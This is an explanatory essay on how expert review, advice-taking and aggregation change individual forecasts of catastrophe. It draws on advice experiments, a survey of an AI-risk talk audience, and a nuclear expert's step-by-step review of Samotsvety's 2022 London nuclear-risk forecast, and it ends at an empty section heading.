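# How expert review changes an individual's forecast of catastrophic or existential risk

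## Forecasts of catastrophe and the ways a reviewer can change them

In expert review of a catastrophe forecast, a person or small team estimates the probability of a disaster, such as a nuclear strike, a pandemic or human extinction, and a specialist in that hazard then examines the assumptions, the reasoning and the number. For example, in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, asked whether people should leave London. Samotsvety (2022) pooled the estimates of eight forecasters and put a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion over the next month at about 24 in a million (24 micromorts). For someone with 50 years left to live, this is an expected loss of roughly ten hours of life, and the group did not recommend evacuation. On 26 March, the nuclear expert J. Peter Scoblic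 (2022) called the reasoning questionable in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* and gave an estimate about ten times higher.

Individual forecasts of catastrophe have become common. *Forecasting thread existential risk*, a page on a discussion forum, invited anyone to post a personal probability of existential catastrophe and revise it at any time. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Other forecasts use different definitions, which changes the numbers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest held in 2022, defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

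### Probabilities for events without a record

All of these numbers are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something given what they know, and none came from counting. Betting gives such a number a definite meaning. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on a proposition at odds of 1 to 99 and against it at odds of 1 to 9, and so places its probability between 1% and 10%. A careful bettor may leave this gap because someone eager to take the other side of a bet might know something, not because the bettor's own belief is vague.

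Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but catastrophes offer few or no past cases to count. No two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, so by 2022 the record covered 73 years. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of 73 years without an exchange would be 48%. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 93%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, although the figures differ by a factor of ten. Forecasters have to base the rest of the case for either figure on arguments about how a war would start and spread, and about which past events resemble it.

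Forecasters usually organise those arguments by decomposition. They split the event into steps, give each step a probability conditional on the steps before it, and multiply the probabilities. For a nuclear strike to kill a Londoner, for example, Russia and NATO must first start a nuclear war, a weapon must then hit London, and the person must still be within its reach. Multiplication turns small disagreements into large ones. If a reviewer's probability for each of three steps is 2.15 times the forecaster's, the reviewer's total is about ten times as high. The forecaster can also omit a second route to the disaster, which would raise the total if included, or an intervention, meaning an action that could prevent, stop or soften the catastrophe, which would lower it.

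A reviewer can find some errors in a forecast without knowing what will happen, because the forecaster's judgments contradict one another. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn about people who judge a war somewhere in the world to be less likely than their separate estimates for each region imply.

### Scoring, and why extinction escapes it

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. A meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and a few hundred such forecasts are enough for a rough check. Checking probabilities measured in thousandths takes thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. Calibration is also only part of accuracy, because a meteorologist who gave the yearly average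 chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but of little use to anyone making plans for a particular day.

Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Karger and colleagues compare two of them. Call *f* the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The Brier score is 2 × (1 − *f*)², which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of *f*, which runs from 0 (best) down to minus infinity. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best, on their own expectations, by reporting what they really believe. For a rare disaster the two rules give these scores:

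| Probability given to the disaster | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Log, no disaster | Log, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1.996 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The Brier score hardly separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, even after a disaster. The logarithmic score does separate them, which is why Karger and colleagues prefer it for very small probabilities. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly zero if the event occurs. But when no disaster happens, which is nearly always, both rules give the two forecasts almost the same score.

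Scores are misleading for forecasts of human extinction. It has never happened, so there are no past cases to check forecasts against, and nobody would remain to score them if it did. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anyone is left to calculate one. This gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to lower their estimate towards zero, while one who wants to raise the alarm has a reason to increase it. Some scholars would use scoring rules that penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues object that such rules would mix advocacy into the forecast, and would instead let policymakers weigh the two kinds of error afterwards.

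Forecasters' records on short-range questions have so far given little guidance about whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes had become known. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and a simple rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. Still, nobody can yet identify the accurate forecasters in that group and adopt their view of extinction.

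### Odds, and two ways of averaging

When two people's estimates differ by a factor of ten, percentages are awkward for comparing them, and odds often work better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% corresponds to odds of 1:99 and 10% to odds of 1:9. On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, multiplying the odds by a given factor always moves an estimate the same distance, so going from 1:1,000 to 1:100 is as large a change as going from 1:100 to 1:10.

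A forecaster who splits the difference between two estimates gets a different result depending on whether they average the probabilities or the log-odds. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of 1/99 × 1/9, or about 1 to 29.8. That is a probability of about 3.2%, so the first result is about 1.7 times the second.

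There are serious arguments for both the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for a person who believes that one of the experts is well calibrated but has no idea which. It also argues that the geometric mean can produce incoherent probabilities. In one example, exactly one of three events must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to about 97% instead of 100%.

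Several readers who replied to the essay favored averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. The arithmetic mean of two probabilities barely depends on how small the smaller one is. Averaged with 10%, estimates of one in a thousand and one in a trillion both give about 5%. One reader simulated experts who had watched the same evolving situation up to different moments. The better-informed experts tended to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds did better across a wide range of settings. The essay's reply is that a single careless source can shift an average of log-odds by any amount, but can't do that to an average of probabilities. That reply has some force for extinction forecasts, where one careless estimate of zero would outweigh all the others.

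The scale people use to answer also affects their forecasts, before any averaging. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that presented the tournament's results, highlighted the finding that members of the general public who gave their answers as odds put the risk of extinction six orders of magnitude lower than those who gave percentages.

### Reasons and testimony

A reviewer can change a forecast by giving reasons or by testimony, which means stating their own number. Reasons are facts, mechanisms or errors that the forecaster can check, so they carry weight even if the reviewer is an anonymous stranger. A number given without reasons carries weight only to the extent that the forecaster trusts the reviewer.

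The London case contained both. Samotsvety (2022) attributed a factor of three in the tenfold gap to Scoblic's doubt that the intended readers would get out of the city in time, and another factor of 1.5 to 3 to how he had combined earlier estimates. Multiplied together, these explain a factor of 4.5 to 9. This is the forecasters' own accounting, and they had an obvious interest in explaining most of the gap. Still, it reduces most of the disagreement to how quickly people would leave and how to average a list of estimates, and someone could gather evidence on both questions.

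A forecaster may count the same evidence twice by accepting a reviewer's argument and then moving again towards a number that the argument produced. They may also treat disagreement as new information when they had already accounted for it. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded to reviewers of his estimate of AI risk and distinguished the arguments he found persuasive from the fact that others disagreed. He had already allowed, to some extent, for the many thoughtful people who rated the risk lower than he did, so their numbers should have moved him less than they would have moved someone who had never heard the opposing view.

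In review, the forecaster remains the author of the estimate and has to decide how far to move it. Psychologists call the fraction of the distance a person moves towards an adviser's number the weight of advice. Averaging a panel doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because an organiser collects the estimates and computes a middle value. This can work very well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in its tournament beat individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. But averaging can leave a faulty assumption in place in every estimate. In deference, the forecaster adopts the expert's number without examining the reasons for it.

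### Knowing a hazard and putting a number on it

A domain expert has specialist knowledge of the hazard, such as nuclear strategy, virology or AI, with or without a forecasting record. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The term comes from research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who each year gave the title to the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Winkler and Murphy, writing about weather forecasters, had already proposed judging people who assess probabilities on their grasp of the subject (the substantive standard) and on whether their probabilities behave as probabilities should (the normative standard). A virologist can understand how a pathogen spreads but have no practice in telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

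The evidence that skilled generalists beat experts is weaker than popular accounts of Tetlock's work suggest. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the available studies and found few real comparisons. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one, an unpublished extension of an earlier study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, concedes in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst in a much-cited study of 2013–2014. In the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock rejected the idea that experts are useless, but said that on some questions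 they know less than they think.

The 2022 tournament also supports this. Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy on the 38 questions, though their errors differed by subject. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts did worse on green hydrogen, with a median forecast of $3.50 a kilogram for the 2024 price, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. In both cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only where that change happened. A forecaster who hears a high estimate of risk from an expert in a dangerous technology has reason to ask whether it partly reflects the same expectation of fast change.

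### Three tests for a reviewed forecast

To judge how review changed a forecast, a reader needs to know what the reviewer found, how far the number moved, and what evidence there is that the forecast improved. The reviewer may have found a wrong fact, a missing step or an arithmetic error, or may only have had a different opinion. The size of the change should be given as a ratio or in odds as well as in percentage points, because a fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point but halves the risk.

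Karger and colleagues offer a formula for scoring how much an explanation improves a forecast's accuracy. If *p* is the original forecast, *d* is the change the explanation produced, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *d* − *y*)². Suppose a reviewer persuades someone to move from 1% to 5%. The explanation scores −0.0024 if the event does not happen and +0.0776 if it does, even though the reasons for the revision are the same. If the event is human extinction, nobody would be left to record the positive score.

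Whether review has improved a forecast of catastrophe has to be judged on weaker evidence than the outcome. The strongest such evidence is the correction of a demonstrable mistake. Samotsvety's nuclear risk update of October 2022 changed its published estimates within a day after the group found an error in how it had aggregated them, and the correction could be checked without waiting to see whether a war occurred. Removing a contradiction between two of a forecaster's probabilities is also some evidence of improvement, as is better performance on early-warning questions that resolve within a year or two, provided those questions bear on the catastrophe. Moving closer to the reviewer's number is not evidence by itself, since the reviewer may be wrong.

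## What experiments with checkable answers show about taking advice

To test whether advice improves people's estimates, psychologists have asked questions with known answers, such as the dates of historical events. In the usual design, the judge-adviser experiment, one person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate (the advice) and then gives a final answer. The experimenter can measure how far the judge moved and, knowing the correct answer, whether the move made the judge more accurate. Nobody can measure that change in accuracy for a forecast of human extinction.

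*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports an experiment with 30 undergraduates. Each student first answered fifteen questions about events of the last 300 years. A computer then repeated the questions and showed each student their own first answer beside one picked at random from 50 that other students had given earlier. Students could use or ignore this advice. They earned a small bonus for each final answer with a below-average error, but never saw the correct answers.

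One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, sees an adviser's answer of 1830, and settles on 1885. The weight of advice, the fraction of the way the student moved, is:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.27

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The canal opened in 1869, so this student's error fell from 36 years to 16.

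The average weight on advice in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and the average error fell by about 20%, from 56.2 years to 44.8. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Yaniv calculated with hindsight that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Yet raising the weight by 0.17 on every question would have reduced the errors by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight, and the exact amount mattered much less.

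### Why people underuse advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found the same underuse of advice in three studies, and a fourth measured how much people would pay for it. People quickly judged how reliable an adviser was, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. People could tell good advisers from poor ones but gave both too little weight. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If he is right, a reviewer who explains a number should have more influence than one who only states it.

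Knowledgeable people moved less than others, especially when the advice was far from their own view. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 people advice at three distances from their first answers. The more accurate half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. The less accurate half gave weights between 0.44 and 0.53, with no steady decline as distance increased. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people who saw two, four or eight opinions at once also heavily discounted the ones far from their own. Well-informed forecasters are therefore most likely to discount a specialist's estimate when it is far from their own, such as when the two differ by a factor of ten.

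*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the adviser implied poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it implied good advice. The true average may be somewhat lower, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the published record. With a neutral description, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions of fact but 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices. Forecasts of catastrophe are also uncertain, so forecasters may be more open to advice than the experiments with historical dates suggest.

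The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. If six people out of ten ignore the advice and four adopt it fully, the average is 0.4 even though nobody compromised. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a more recent meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and distinguishes between declining advice, adopting it fully and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

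Some of this caution may be reasonable. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that outside the laboratory, trusting too much can do them great harm. Advisers in experiments usually have no reason to mislead anyone, but someone who reviews a forecast of catastrophe may have a career or a cause that depends on how seriously people take the hazard.

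### When averaging two estimates helps

The Suez example also shows why a second opinion is useful even when the adviser knows no more than the judge. The judge first answered 1905, which was 36 years too late, and the adviser answered 1830, which was 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is off by only a year and a half. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses the term "bracketing" for two estimates on opposite sides of the truth. Whenever this happens, the error of the averaged estimate is smaller than the mean of the two separate errors.

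If the adviser had instead said 1945, which is 76 years too late, the average would have been 1925. Its error of 56 years is exactly midway between the two people's errors, so the judge would have done better to ignore the advice. The judge doesn't know the answer and so can't tell which case applies. Over many questions, though, averaging is more accurate than picking one of the two people at random, because it does better in cases like the first and no worse in cases like the second.

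Averaging two people's estimates helps less when they share an error. Suppose each person's estimate of a date contains a random error with a standard deviation of 20 years, independent of the other's. Averaging the two reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error by 29%, from 20 years to 14.1. If both people also date every event 30 years too late because they learned history from the same faulty book, averaging reduces the typical error by only 8%, from 36.1 years to 33.2. Adding estimates from a hundred more readers of that book would still leave the typical error above 30 years, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

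Equal weights are best when the judge and adviser are equally accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the best weight for unequal pairs, assuming independent errors and no systematic bias in either person. The adviser's weight should be the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the judge's variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice should get 75%, giving the final estimate a variance of 0.75. If the judge overrates their own relative ability threefold, they will give the advice 50%, and the variance will be 1. A badly chosen weight therefore does much less harm than ignoring the advice, which would leave the variance at 3.

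Many people nevertheless choose one estimate and discard the other. In Soll and Larrick's (2009) model, as summarised by Bednarik and Schultze, whether choosing or averaging is better depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how well the judge can detect the difference, and how much the two people's information overlaps. Averaging is usually more accurate unless one person is clearly better and the judge can see it. In four experiments, though, people chose a single estimate in close to 50% of cases and averaged in only about 20%. In most of the rest, they weighted the estimates unequally. People seem to understand averaging better when their own view is not involved. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own.

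Telling people how good an adviser is does not stop them from underusing the advice either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers of differing skill. Participants adapted to each adviser and generally became more accurate, but they gave too much weight to their own judgment, even in an experiment where they were told about the adviser's performance and their own. They fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when they had the better advisers.

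### Panels that estimate, discuss and estimate again

Organisations often get estimates from a panel of specialists. In the Delphi method, panel members give private estimates, see the group's anonymous answers, and then estimate again. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a Delphi-style procedure associated with Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues, adds a structured discussion. Participants research a question and answer it privately, question one another's reasoning and evidence, and give a second private answer. The organiser averages the second answers.

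In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants in eight groups 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef. After ten days of discussion by email, 58 participants took part in a second round, and 45 of them changed at least one answer. The researchers could later check the answers to 13 of the questions. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers. The second round improved both individual and group estimates overall, although some revisions made an answer worse.

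Corrections could be large. In one exchange, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a diver would count, on average, in a two-minute tow at one reef. One participant pointed out that the previous year's figure was 0.05 and that a more than tenfold rise was unlikely. The next day another participant changed an estimate of 60 to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14, so the estimate went from more than 400 times too high to about four times too high. Someone else lowered their guess after realising that they had the reef's location wrong.

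Every group in the study held a discussion, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from discussion and how much from thinking about the question a second time. Some evidence comes from other subjects, including yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to forecasts of catastrophe. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by people who helped develop IDEA, reports that the procedure helped experts predict which research findings would replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* says that it did well against prediction markets in early studies.

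Hemming and colleagues also asked whether they could have picked the best participants in advance. They found no clear differences in accuracy between professional backgrounds, and they cite earlier research in many fields in which years of experience and peer recommendations failed to predict good estimates.

The best-known evidence of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyzed more than 80,000 probability estimates, made over about two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their estimates were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Tetlock's later tournaments for US intelligence were more encouraging, because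 some people stayed accurate from year to year, and short training in probability and working in teams both helped. The tournaments did not settle whether generalists forecast better than specialists.

### A public talk about AI risk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard University book event featuring Nate Soares. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

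In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the responses of 89 people who answered both times. The main question asked for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. This outcome is broader than extinction as the 2022 tournament defined it. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

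The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The changes depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
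| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row covers ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they acknowledge that the evidence for a downward trend is weak. The rest of the table fits the judge-adviser experiments, in which people who know more change their estimates less after receiving advice.

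None of this is evidence that the audience's estimates became more accurate. An argument full of errors can also persuade newcomers, and a talk by someone who thinks the risk is small might have lowered the same people's estimates. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Before the talk, the audience's median was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the similar question in that survey did not assume unimpeded development. The talk moved the audience further from the researchers, but that doesn't show that the estimates got worse.

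In Yaniv's third experiment, people changed their answers in response to advice but became hardly more accurate. A computer generated the advice for 76 people by shifting their own first answers up or down by 15 to 75 years, so half of it pointed away from the truth. They gave it average weights of 0.23 to 0.38, within the usual range for advice from real people. Their average error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years. Someone who saw only the first and final answers could not have told this experiment from the ones in which advice reduced errors by a fifth.

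The Harvard audience's average confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and newcomers gained the most. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that people had genuinely changed their beliefs. That may be right, but Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that revising an opinion after hearing others can leave people more confident in less accurate judgments. They attribute this to agreement among sources that are not independent of one another, and a talk and a book by the same person are clearly not independent.

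### What carries over to rare catastrophes

The safest lesson for forecasts of catastrophe is that a second person can find blunders, such as a misplaced reef or an estimate a hundred times too high. Forecasters of catastrophe probably also discount advice that is far from their own estimates. This may be one reason months of argument in the 2022 risk tournament did not bring experts and superforecasters into agreement, although people can also disagree for good reasons.

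The advice to give a peer's estimate half the weight is much harder to apply to forecasts of extinction. In Yaniv's first experiment, the students and their advisers came from the same population, and he could compare their errors. Bednarik and Schultze's formula requires the size of each person's typical error, which nobody has for these forecasts. It also assumes that the errors are independent, but a reviewer of a published forecast normally reads the forecaster's number before producing one. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2026), co-written by Jack Soll of Duke University, observes that people who ask for advice sometimes make it less independent by sharing their preliminary conclusions. A forecaster can avoid this by asking for the reviewer's number before sharing their own, as IDEA does with its private estimates.

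Even the weight of advice is ambiguous for very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1%, a reviewer says 1%, and the forecaster moves to 0.3%. The weight is 0.22 when measured in percentage points, which looks like the usual underuse of advice, but 0.48 in log-odds, which is close to an even compromise. Experiments with dates don't have this problem, because a year is the same length anywhere on the scale.

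Shared errors are a more serious obstacle. Specialists in a hazard often read the same studies, use the same few historical cases and learn from the same teachers, so their estimates may well err in the same direction. An experimenter asking about historical dates would eventually notice if everyone's answers were 30 years too late. But if a forecaster and a reviewer overlook the same way of stopping a nuclear war, they may agree closely, and no later measurement may ever reveal the omission.

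## A forecast of a nuclear strike on London, reviewed by a nuclear expert

The forecasters and the reviewer each gave an overall probability and a probability for every step of their reasoning. Comparing the steps gives a different explanation for their disagreement from the one the forecasters offered.

### Eight forecasters and four steps

Samotsvety (2022) collected the forecasts between 6 and 10 March 2022. Five of the eight forecasters belonged to the group, and the other three also had good records. The group had won the first two seasons of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) described its score as around twice as good as the next team's.

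The forecasters estimated the risk of dying within a month because of a nuclear explosion in London. The answer would be zero if no weapon hit the city, and otherwise the percentage of Londoners who died, reduced by the forecasters' estimate of how many reasonable people would already have left because of warning signs. The forecast was written partly for members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in London.

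The forecasters split the question into four probabilities. They gave a 0.067% chance that NATO and Russia would start a nuclear war within the month, and an 18% chance that a weapon would then hit central London. They gave a 25% chance that someone who was paying attention would fail to get out first, and a 78% chance that the explosion would kill a person who was still there. The product is:

0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.0000235, or about 24 micromorts

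Nuño Sempere, one of the eight, published a simple model for the chance of a nuclear exchange. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Sempere counted 69 years without an exchange since 1953, which gave a chance of 1/71, or 1.4%, for the next year. That is about 0.12% a month. He halved this to 0.06% because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. Another forecaster, commenting on Samotsvety's post, started from 0.1% a year, multiplied it by ten because of the war in Ukraine, and got about 0.08% a month. The two results are close, but each depends on a multiplier that the forecaster chose by judgment.

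One reader guessed that the forecast was ten to a hundred times too low, since March 2022 was no ordinary month. Misha Yagudin, another of the forecasters, replied that the average risk of nuclear war covers both quiet and dangerous periods, which limits how far the risk in a crisis can exceed it. If periods as tense as March 2022 make up a tenth of the time, the risk during them can be at most ten times the average, because otherwise they would account for more than the total risk. A hundredfold increase would require such periods to make up less than 1% of the time, and Yagudin thought anyone following Russian policy should have considered a serious worsening in Ukraine much more likely than that. The reader dropped the hundredfold figure but still thought it reasonable to say the forecast was ten times too low.

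The eight individual totals ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the remaining six, which ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. The published result was 24 micromorts, almost eight times the 3.1 it would have been with the two extremes included.

One forecaster had given only a 5% chance of a hit on London after a nuclear exchange, the lowest figure in the group, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. A reader of Samotsvety's post who knew more about missile defence explained that London had almost none, and the forecaster raised his estimate to about 8–10%. This correction did not change the group's estimate of 24 micromorts, because the group had already excluded the lowest figure.

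### A fifteenfold gap

Scoblic is a senior fellow at New America, a think tank, and had worked on the approval of the New START arms-control treaty as a US Senate committee official. He wrote the review with help from Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team. Rosenberg called it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. Scoblic was reluctant to give any numbers. He quoted James Acton, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and said he could not estimate even the order of magnitude of the probability of nuclear use. But he supplied a figure for each step so that the two sides could see where they differed:

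| Step | Forecasters | Reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| London hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| No escape beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people killed | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death over one month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The reviewer's total is about 370 micromorts. The four ratios multiply to a little under 16, and the published totals, which involve some rounding, differ by a factor of 15. Both sides called this difference an order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, the chance of a hit on London accounts for almost half of the gap, the chance of escape for more than a third, and the chance of an exchange for about a sixth.

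Scoblic and the forecasters agreed on the share of people killed only after clearing up a misunderstanding. He first thought they meant a single "tactical" weapon, one designed for battlefield use. Using an online blast calculator, he found that killing 78% of the 1.6 million people in central London would take an explosion of about one megaton, and he knew of no tactical weapon that large. He estimated that a tactical weapon would immediately kill about 8%. The forecasters then told him that they had also considered attacks with one or more larger strategic weapons, and he accepted the 78% figure.

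With the 8% figure, his total would have been about 38 micromorts, only 1.6 times the forecasters' own. The two sides would still have differed by a factor of nearly 16 over everything before the explosion, but a misreading would have happened to offset most of that difference.

### What the reviewer objected to

Scoblic first objected that the forecast skipped conventional fighting, which he thought 95% likely to come before any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. History offers some guide to the chance of such fighting, since the two sides had come close to it many times and had largely avoided it. He put the chance of a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops within a year at 5%, the midpoint of a range from zero to 10%. To estimate the chance that such a war would turn nuclear, he informally asked other nuclear experts and combined their widely varying answers with his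 own judgment to reach 25%. Multiplying the two gives the 1.25% in the table.

Some of the forecasters had already started with conventional war in their calculations, and adding that step barely changed the result. The step is more useful for deciding when to leave. On Scoblic's figures, someone who stayed in London would have a risk of about 0.4% over the year, but this would rise to about 9% if NATO and Russian troops began fighting in earnest. A resident could therefore wait for the fighting to start and then go. Scoblic's monthly figure spreads the danger evenly over the year, and he acknowledged that the risk was lower before any fighting. When a reader asked how he was acting on his estimate, he replied that he lived a few blocks from the White House, wasn't suggesting that anyone evacuate, and would happily attend a conference in London. His number was fifteen times higher than the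 forecasters', but he gave the same advice.

He also objected that the forecasters gave safeguards too much credit. They had cited "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War and lessons from past close calls to explain why they started from a low risk. Scoblic followed their link for the new methods and found an encyclopedia article on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. He then considered other measures they might have meant. In 1994 the two countries agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews can retarget them in seconds. The United States had moved to one warhead on each of its land-based missiles, which makes them less tempting targets, but Russia had not done the same. He argued that the lessons from close calls reduce the risk only if the two presidents who can order a launch have learned them. Meanwhile, several arms-control treaties had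 collapsed.

The date of the hotline is the clearest factual error in the exchange, but it is harder to know how correcting it should change the forecast. Scoblic asked the forecasters how much the new methods had lowered their estimate. Without an answer, nobody can work out how much the correction should raise it.

Scoblic most sharply criticized the forecasters' 18% estimate of the chance that London would be hit after Russia and NATO had fired nuclear weapons at each other. The forecasters had argued that Russia would be less likely to attack large numbers of civilians, and that each stage of a crisis would offer chances to stop. Scoblic replied that Russian doctrine lists "administrative and political centers" among its targets, and that London is obviously one of them. He also pointed out that their estimate gave London an 82% chance of escaping even after such an exchange. Strategists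 had argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control a nuclear war at that point, and he thought the forecasters had confidently taken a side without explaining why.

The doctrine shows that London is a likely target in a large nuclear war, but not how likely a small nuclear war is to become a large one. Scoblic himself suggested that if Russia attacked Britain while trying to limit the war, it might first choose a military site such as the submarine base at Faslane. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. This is weak evidence, since planners may design the exercise to rehearse that outcome.

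Scoblic's last objection was about evacuation. He raised the chance of failing to escape from 25% to 70% because he thought a nuclear war that had already broken out on the Continent could reach London quickly, and too many people would be trying to leave at once. The increase partly reflected the same pessimism about controlling escalation as his 65% for a strike on London, so the two criticisms were not independent.

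### Whether two corrections close the gap

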